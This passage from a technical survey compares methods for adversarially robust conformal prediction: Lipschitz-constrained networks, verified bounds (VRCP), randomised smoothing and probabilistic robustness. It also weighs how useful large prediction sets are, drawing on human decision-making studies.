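A constrained network also lets the user keep the ordinary small sets and find out how far their coverage could fall. Gendler and colleagues proposed a lower bound on this coverage, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof. The proof treats the bound as a fixed number although it depends on the calibration data, so the bound can fail.

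The replacement audit needs a further set of m labelled images. It computes the worst score each image's true label could have within the radius, then counts the images whose worst score stays under the ordinary threshold. An exact binomial bound turns that count into a guaranteed minimum coverage. Splitting the permitted chance of failure across roughly 2m bounds makes the guarantee hold for all radii at once, so the user needn't choose one in advance. For example, if the true label stays in the set in the worst case for 85% of 5,000 images, the guaranteed coverage is about 82%, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The sets don't grow, but the user has to accept whatever coverage results.

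### Verification software and its loose bounds

Verification software can bound the output of a network that has no built-in limit. Given an input and a radius, it computes the range of possible values layer by layer and returns a lower and an upper limit for each output. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, by Jeary and colleagues, uses these limits with the HPS score in two ways. VRCP-I calibrates as usual and, for each new input, keeps every label whose lowest possible score is under the threshold. VRCP-C sets the threshold using the highest possible score of the true label for each calibration image, then treats new inputs normally.

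Both versions are valid however loose the limits are, but loose limits enlarge the sets. For example, an HPS threshold of 0.82 admits labels with a probability of at least 0.18. If no permitted change can raise the probability of the label "fox" above 0.10, an exact verifier would exclude it, but a verifier that can only prove a limit of 0.25 has to include it.

Exact verification is too slow for most networks, so Jeary and colleagues used two fast approximate tools, CROWN and α-CROWN. These use a pair of straight-line bounds in place of each non-linear unit that might switch on or off within the radius. Each replacement adds some slack, which accumulates with depth, so they had to use small networks with two to four convolutional layers. The next table gives set sizes under a PGD attack at a 90% target, with coverage in brackets.

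| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clean accuracy | 76.5% | 55.7% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.72 (87.8%) | 6.70 (89.0%) | 38.20 (88.6%) |
| VRCP-I | 4.45 (98.6%) | 22.53 (97.1%) | 72.49 (95.8%) |
| VRCP-C | 5.02 (99.5%) | 23.68 (98.3%) | 77.76 (96.5%) |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 8.36 (98.3%) | 26.38 (92.5%) | 90.64 (93.1%) |

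The attack lowered ordinary conformal prediction's coverage by only one or two points, yet VRCP-I's sets are 1.9 to 3.4 times as large, with coverage well above the target. PGD may have missed some damaging changes, but the increase in set size is large enough that loose bounds probably account for much of it. VRCP-C's sets are 5% to 13% larger than VRCP-I's, but it verifies only the calibration images, while VRCP-I has to verify every new input. On CIFAR-100, α-CROWN took 7.2 seconds per image, so verifying 4,500 calibration images would take nine hours.

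Jeary and colleagues did not use adversarial training because they assumed the attack radius was unknown at training time. They state that both versions of VRCP would benefit from it, as it makes networks easier to verify and the bounds tighter. The reasoning is sound, because a network whose units rarely switch within the radius leaves the verifier little to approximate. One can also train on the verifier's bounds directly, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2018 with simple interval bounds. But the paper includes no run with either kind of training, and Massena and colleagues followed its recipe for their own VRCP models, so the size of the gain and the resulting loss of accuracy are unknown.

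### The three routes compared

The table sets the CIFAR-10 results side by side, with one result on a harder data set for each route.

| | Smoothing, PTT and RCT | Lipschitz-bounded network | Verification, VRCP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yan and colleagues | Massena and colleagues | Jeary and colleagues |
| Norm | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | any the verifier supports |
| CIFAR-10 set size (radius) | 2.29 (0.125) | 1.89 (0.03) | 4.45 (0.03) |
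| Harder data set (radius) | CIFAR-100: 18.30 (0.125) | ImageNet: 111 (0.02) | CIFAR-100: 22.53 (0.02) |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 75.2% on noisy images | 72.6% for one network | 76.5% |
| Computation per input | 256 passes | 1 pass | 1 pass plus verification, 0.5 to 7.2 s |

The accuracy figures are 13 to 17 points below the standard network's 89.9%, but for different reasons. Smoothing loses accuracy because of the noise, the constrained network because of its constraint, and verification because it requires a small network. The 75.2% is for Gendler and colleagues' network at σ = 0.25, not the one Yan and colleagues used.

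The noise-trained network gives a stronger guarantee than VRCP with about half the labels, since a certificate for changes of length 0.125 also covers changes of length 0.03. Jeary and colleagues reached the opposite ranking because they applied smoothing to a network that was not trained for it. With 4,096 copies and no RCT, smoothed sets average 1.82 labels at radius 0.125, about as many as the constrained network's sets at 0.03. The constrained network's main advantage at these small radii is speed, since it needs one pass through the network instead of thousands. Massena and colleagues leave its behaviour at 0.125 and above to future work.

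VRCP's support for other norms is less of an advantage than it seems. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, VRCP-I's sets averaged 2.26 labels. A perturbation of this size changes each pixel value by at most about a quarter of one of its 255 steps, and its ℓ2 norm is at most 0.055. The smoothing certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 therefore covers it, with sets of nearly the same size. That certificate covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.0023, which is still only a fourteenth of the usual 8/255.

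## Whether large robust sets are useful

A rule that returns all K labels with probability 0.9 and none otherwise has 90% coverage under any attack, because it ignores the input. Its sets average 0.9K labels, so a method whose sets average more than that at 90% coverage does worse than this rule.

### Comparing sets with a rule that ignores the input

When all classes are equally common, no other rule that ignores the input does better, because each label such a rule lists is correct with probability 1/K, which makes its coverage equal to its average set size divided by K. RSCP+ with plain scores and Qian and Xing's more strongly trained ResNets on TinyImageNet both used more labels than such a rule needs for 90% coverage.

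Methods that beat the input-ignoring rule do so by very different amounts, which average set size alone doesn't show. The share of listed labels that are correct, which equals coverage divided by average set size, is a better guide. For the input-ignoring rule, it is always 1/K. The table assumes 90% coverage throughout.

| Sets | Average size | Input-ignoring rule | Listed labels that are correct | Same share for the rule |
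|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified, ℓ2 radius 0.125 | 2.15 | 9 | 42% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 4.6 | 9 | 20% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained, PGD at 8/255 | 23.8 | 90 | 3.8% | 1% |
| ImageNet, certified, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 10.3 | 900 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, certified, ℓ2 radius 0.75 | 275 | 900 | 0.33% | 0.1% |

The ImageNet sets at radius 0.25 are almost five times as large as the smallest CIFAR-10 sets, but a label in one of them is 87 times as likely to be right as a label picked at random from all the classes. A label in a CIFAR-10 set at radius 0.5 is only twice as likely to be right as a random one.

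The 0.9K benchmark is too lenient when some classes are much more common than others. If 95% of the traffic on a network is normal, a rule that always returns the label "normal" has 95% coverage with one label per set, and no attack on the input can change that, but the rule misses every intrusion. On such data, a robust method should at least beat the smallest fixed list of common classes that reaches the target coverage.

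### The price when attacks are rare

A set with every label gives the user no information about the input, so they must decide as they would have without the model, and the computation is wasted. Yan and colleagues call such predictions "uninformative and useless". Most smaller certified sets, however, protect only against tiny changes to the input, such as an ℓ2 change of 0.125.

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) object in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* that a method built for the worst case can return large sets even for clean inputs that are easy to classify, which makes more work for whoever reads the sets.

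Rare attacks barely change average coverage. Suppose an adversary alters 1% of inputs, and ordinary conformal prediction with 90% coverage misses the true label on all of them. Overall coverage is then 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%. This drop of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation of about two points either way from calibrating on 1,000 random examples. An adversary who attacked only inputs whose sets would have contained the true label could lower coverage to 89.0%.

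The user could make up the loss without any robust method, by calibrating ordinary conformal prediction at a higher level:

| Inputs attacked | Overall coverage if every attacked input is a miss | Clean coverage needed to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 100% |

At 10% this remedy fails, because every clean input would have to count towards the target, and only full sets can guarantee that.

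Robust sets add many more labels than calibrating ordinary sets at 90.9% does. Suppose a certified method adds one label to every set, which is roughly what happens on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.125. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked, users read 10,000 extra labels, and the true label appears in about 90 more sets. That is about 111 extra labels for each attacked input the method covers. The ratio falls to 11 if 10% of inputs are attacked and rises to 1,111 if 0.1% are. It is higher still if ordinary sets would have contained the true labels of some attacked inputs anyway. The certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker who exceeds the radius.

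Overall coverage is the wrong measure, however, when attacked inputs matter more than others. People attack a fraud filter or a malware scanner to get a particular item through. Suppose a miss on a clean input adds 1 to the loss and a miss on an attacked input adds 1,000. In the example above, ordinary conformal prediction has 89.1% overall coverage but misses all 100 attacked inputs, along with 990 clean ones. The attacked 1% of inputs therefore accounts for 99% of the total loss.

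The 1% rate can also change. An attacker who finds that alterations work has a reason to make more of them, so a low past rate is weak evidence of the rate after a weakness becomes known. The mixture calculation suits accidental disturbances with a stable frequency better than deliberate attacks.

### What a large set can still do

A set of 60 labels out of 1,000 rules out 940, which is equivalent to about four of the roughly ten halvings needed to identify a single label. Whether that is useful depends on which labels remain. For deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat, a set of 60 edible species is more useful than a set of two species, one of which is deadly.

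A system can also use set size to decide which inputs need human review. For example, it could act on sets of up to three labels and send larger ones to a reviewer. Large robust sets then take up reviewers' time but don't directly cause wrong decisions, and a set containing every label means that the system abstains.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't carry over unchanged to the inputs on which such a system acts. The misses may concentrate in the small sets. If the system acts on a share s of inputs, up to 0.1/s of those decisions could rest on a set without the true label, which is 12.5% when s is 0.8 and 20% when s is 0.5. Sending more inputs to review therefore weakens the guarantee for the rest. Full sets always contain the true label, so sending them to review removes only successes from the average.

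An attacker could target the review queue. Cresswell notes that a perturbation can leave coverage intact while greatly enlarging the sets. Certified coverage alone doesn't prevent this, but the smoothing in RSCP limits it. The raised threshold admits labels with a smoothed score of up to τ + ε/σ, and an alteration can lower a wrong label's score by at most ε/σ, so the set for an altered image can contain only labels whose score on the clean image was at most τ + 2ε/σ. With ε/σ equal to 0.5 and τ equal to 0.50 on the 0-to-1 scale, the raised threshold is 0.69, and an attack can add labels with clean scores of up to 0.84. Sampling error would widen the range further.

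The strongest reason to accept the larger sets that come with a certificate is that uncertified defences depend on guessing the attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that stronger or adaptive attacks have defeated many empirical defences. Calibration on attacked data has the same weakness. A certificate removes the need to predict the attacker's method, but the user still has to choose a norm and a radius.

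### People deciding with prediction sets

Several experiments have tested whether prediction sets help people choose the right label. None involved an adversary, so they are evidence about how people respond to set size, but only indirect evidence about robust sets.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Participants identified everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds (20 classes), emotions in online comments (10 classes), or the type of a named entity in a sentence (10 classes). One group had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the top three. The conformal sets averaged 1.68 labels for objects, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for named entities.

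On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given the top three labels or no help. The effect compared with the top three labels was medium-sized. The sets significantly sped people up only on the named-entity task.

The benefit depended heavily on one-label sets. Accuracy fell as sets grew, and the advantage over the other groups was largest when the set had a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% for the fixed three labels. The drop is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. At any given set size, people did about equally well under both procedures, but the less efficient one produced fewer one-label sets. This suggests that a robust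 method reduces usefulness most when it turns one-label sets into two- or three-label sets.

Conformal sets also helped people much less when Cresswell and colleagues replaced the model for the photographs, which had 83.3% accuracy, with one at 61.1%. Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so robust sets may help people less both because they are larger and because the model is less accurate.

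On the emotion and named-entity tasks, the model's top label was more accurate than people using its sets. Cresswell and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a human in the loop may be the most robust defence against adversarial examples, since these by definition don't fool humans, but their own data give reason to doubt this. Participants chose a label from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage they had been told to expect. If they kept relying on the sets at that rate while an attack removed the true label from most sets, they would often be wrong about images they could have recognised unaided.

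#### Forcing a choice from the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a stricter design, in which people must choose from the set. The data were 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images in 16 classes, covering every set that conformal prediction could produce from the study's model and calibration data. Unless the images were too easy, people were more accurate with smaller sets. They were also more accurate under the strict design than under a lenient one that let them pick a label outside the set. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%.

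Under the strict rule, a person can be right only if the set contains the true label. If robust sets have 90% coverage, people must therefore choose correctly from at least 84.4% of the sets that contain the true label to match the 76% accuracy they achieve alone (0.9 × 0.844 ≈ 0.76). A set containing every label neither lowers nor raises their accuracy, because it leaves them to work alone.

The strict rule, which makes people choose a label from the prediction set, is dangerous without robustness. If an attack cut coverage to 30%, as PGD did to the CIFAR-10 classifier in Gendler and colleagues' test, accuracy could not exceed 30% plus the share of cases people got right when the set was empty and the study let them choose from all labels. Certified coverage is therefore more valuable under this rule than in a system where people can overrule the model.

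Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a harm that average accuracy does not measure. A person who would have been right alone may be wrong when the set excludes the correct answer. They propose a way to keep how often this happens below a limit the user chooses, and they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two human studies.

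Robust coverage limits this harm if, as the 2023 study assumes, anyone who would pick the true label from a larger set would also pick it from a smaller one that contains it. Harm can then occur only when the set omits the true label, which under certified 90% coverage happens for at most 10% of inputs, attacked or not. No experiment can verify this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set.

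The same assumption gives a way to choose the coverage target. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez treat each possible threshold as an option to test on people, starting with the middle one. A correct answer implies that the person would also have been right with any smaller set containing the true label. A wrong answer from a set containing the true label implies that they would also have been wrong with any larger set. Each answer therefore shows the outcome under at least about half of the remaining thresholds, so the search finds the most accurate one quickly. For robust sets, this would replace the conventional 90% with whatever target helps people most, but the best target on clean images may not be the best under attack.

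#### Very large sets and corrupted images

The sets in the two studies above had at most 20 labels. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used ImageNet, where sets can be far larger. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images and saw either no predictions, the top label, the top ten labels, or a RAPS set with 95% coverage. The top-label and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities. On clean images, more than half of the sets had at most one label, but about 5% had more than 60.

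On clean images, people given prediction sets were less accurate than people given the top labels. On images with heavy blur, snow or frost, the sets improved accuracy. Calibration used only clean images, but coverage stayed good on the corrupted ones because the sets grew much larger. The abstract describes the advantage as greatest for small sets, while the introduction reports an improvement whatever the set size. The experiment therefore does not establish how large a useful set can be.

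This human study comes closest to a test under attack, and its results favour sets when the model is struggling. But the corruptions were not designed to fool the model. Blurring a picture tends to make a classifier unsure, which enlarges the set, whereas an adversarial change can make it confidently wrong, so that a small set omits the true label. Zhang and colleagues also found that people relied too much on poorly calibrated predictions.

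### What a set is worth to a decision

The experiments above score people mainly by accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that accuracy is a poor general measure of decision quality. A doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

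Hullman and colleagues also point out that the best use of a prediction set is not well defined. Someone with calibrated probabilities (ones that match how often each label is correct) can choose the action with the best expected result. A set doesn't show which of its labels are more credible, so the reader needs another way to choose an action. They cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues that sets are the optimal form of information for decision makers who pick the action with the best worst-case outcome.

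Take a doctor who sees a photograph of a rash and must either treat the patient at home or refer them to a specialist. The payoffs are invented:

| Action | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at home | 10 | 8 | −100 |
| Refer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the set is {eczema, psoriasis}, the worst result of home treatment is 8, which is better than the 5 for referral, so the cautious doctor treats at home. Adding melanoma to the set lowers the worst result to −100, so the doctor refers. Adding five harmless conditions instead would not change the decision, so average set size is only a rough measure of how useful a set is. If the set contains every label, the doctor always refers, as they would without the model.

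A larger set can even improve the decision. With these payoffs, a doctor who weighs outcomes by their probability should refer once the chance of melanoma passes about 4%. An HPS threshold of 0.90 lists only labels with a probability of at least 10%, so a cautious doctor would wrongly choose home treatment for a patient with a 7% risk. At a threshold of 0.96, the two kinds of doctor would nearly agree. At 0.99, which a robust method might use, the cautious doctor would refer everyone with a risk of 1% or more, and most of the extra referrals would be unnecessary.

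Worst-case reasoning suits adversarial settings better than most others, because an opponent chooses which inputs to alter and how. But Hullman and colleagues doubt that worst-case reasoning matches every user's needs. They also warn that practitioners sometimes read the coverage figure, an average, as if it applied to each individual case.

### Weaker guarantees that cost less

Certified coverage demands protection against every change within the radius. Dropping part of that demand can make the sets smaller or the computation cheaper.

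#### Coverage for most perturbations

Ghosh and colleagues replace the worst change with a random one. Their probabilistically robust coverage requires

P[ Y ∈ C(X + ε) ] ≥ 1 − α

where ε is now a random perturbation within the permitted radius, and the probability is over the perturbation as well as the data. Certified coverage satisfies this requirement automatically, but the reverse is not true.

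Their algorithm, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles. For a 90% target and a setting s = 0.05, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random perturbations of each calibration image and compute the true label's score on each.
2. For each image, take the score that 94.7% of its perturbed copies stay under.
3. Set the threshold so that 95% of the calibration images have a step 2 score below it.
4. For a new input, keep every label whose score is under the threshold, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

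The true label's score then stays under the threshold for at least 94.7% of perturbations on about 95% of images, and 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. A larger s allows more failures per image but fewer failing images. At s = 0, the method takes the highest score among each image's perturbations and calibrates at the usual 90%. The extra computation happens only at calibration, so each new input takes one pass through the network instead of hundreds. The method also needs no limit on how fast the score can change.

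Ghosh and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100, RSCP's coverage was far above the target and its sets were large, while aPRCP had coverage closer to the target and smaller sets on clean, noisy and adversarial images. They used a separate variant for worst-case adversarial images. Only the random-noise results follow from the definition, which assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, whereas an adversary chooses the perturbation based on the image.

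The difference is large when images have many pixel values. A random change to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image moves it, on average, only about 1/55 of the change's length in any one direction. If one direction is much more damaging than the others, a random change of length 0.125 moves the image about 0.002 in that direction, while an adversary can move it the full 0.125. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable guarantee against sensor noise but a weak one against someone searching for a failure.

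#### Certify or abstain

A system can return a single label instead of a set when a robustness certificate shows that no permitted change to the input could alter the prediction, and abstain otherwise. Randomised smoothing can provide this certificate, but it needs about 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a proxy that takes less computation, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off, and uses unlabelled calibration images to choose the cut-off.

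The guarantee limits false approvals. Over many future inputs, the system approves an input whose predicted label an attack has changed at most a share α of the time. The one-copy version of the calibration tightens this limit in the same way as RCP1. With a limit of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the stricter limit would be Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%. The paper gives these results for a ResNet on ImageNet in that setting:

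| Method | Inputs approved | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Stand-in alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Stand-in, then smoothing for the inputs it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

Choosing the label takes 50 of the 51 passes, and checking it takes one. The combined version approves more inputs than smoothing does, but the extra approvals are not individually proven and are part of the 5% allowance.

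That allowance, like the coverage guarantee, is an average over all inputs. If the stand-in approves 56% of inputs and false approvals make up 5% of all inputs, an attack could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved labels. Approved labels can also be wrong without an attack. Randomised smoothing approved labels for 70.06% of the images, including correct labels for 56.08% of the images, so about one approved label in five was wrong.

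A system that either certifies one label or rejects the input is more convenient than a set of ten labels for a user who needs one answer or none. For the rejected inputs, a prediction set is better because it gives a reviewer a shortlist to start from. The two could be combined, with a certificate for easy inputs and a robust set for the rest, although the set's coverage among the rejected inputs alone could be well below 90%.

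#### Features the attacker cannot reach

In some applications the attacker controls only part of the input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studies language models that classify network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack. An intruder can pad packets or change how long a connection lasts, but can't set the features that depend on the remote host.

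A threshold calibrated on clean traffic failed once the controllable features changed. Calibrating on traffic with random changes of the same kind restored coverage against those changes. But an attacker who could query the model's score for the true label, and search for changes that made it worse, then cut coverage by up to 19 points, which shows that a guarantee against random changes can fail against an attacker who searches. Li proves that the loss of coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the scores in calibration and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, but nobody can know that distance before the attack.

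The remedy is to classify using only features the attacker can't influence. The attack then leaves the model's input unchanged, so the sets for attacked and clean traffic are identical, and coverage stays at the target without raising the threshold. In 180 attack attempts on three language models, the restricted input never changed. Leaving out only the features the attacker controls directly left a coverage gap of 0.5 to 1.0 points, because other features, such as averages and rates, are computed from them.

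Discarding features lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points. For a model already below 90% accuracy, this loss raises the minimum share of inputs needing two or more labels by the same amount. Li treats empty sets as abstentions and sends them to a human analyst.

The exact guarantee also depends on a correct list of what an attacker can change. Li's attacks alter tables of traffic features, and an altered table may not correspond to packets that anyone could send. No useful list exists for images, because an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversary can change every pixel, and removing every pixel the adversary can change would leave the rule that ignores the input.
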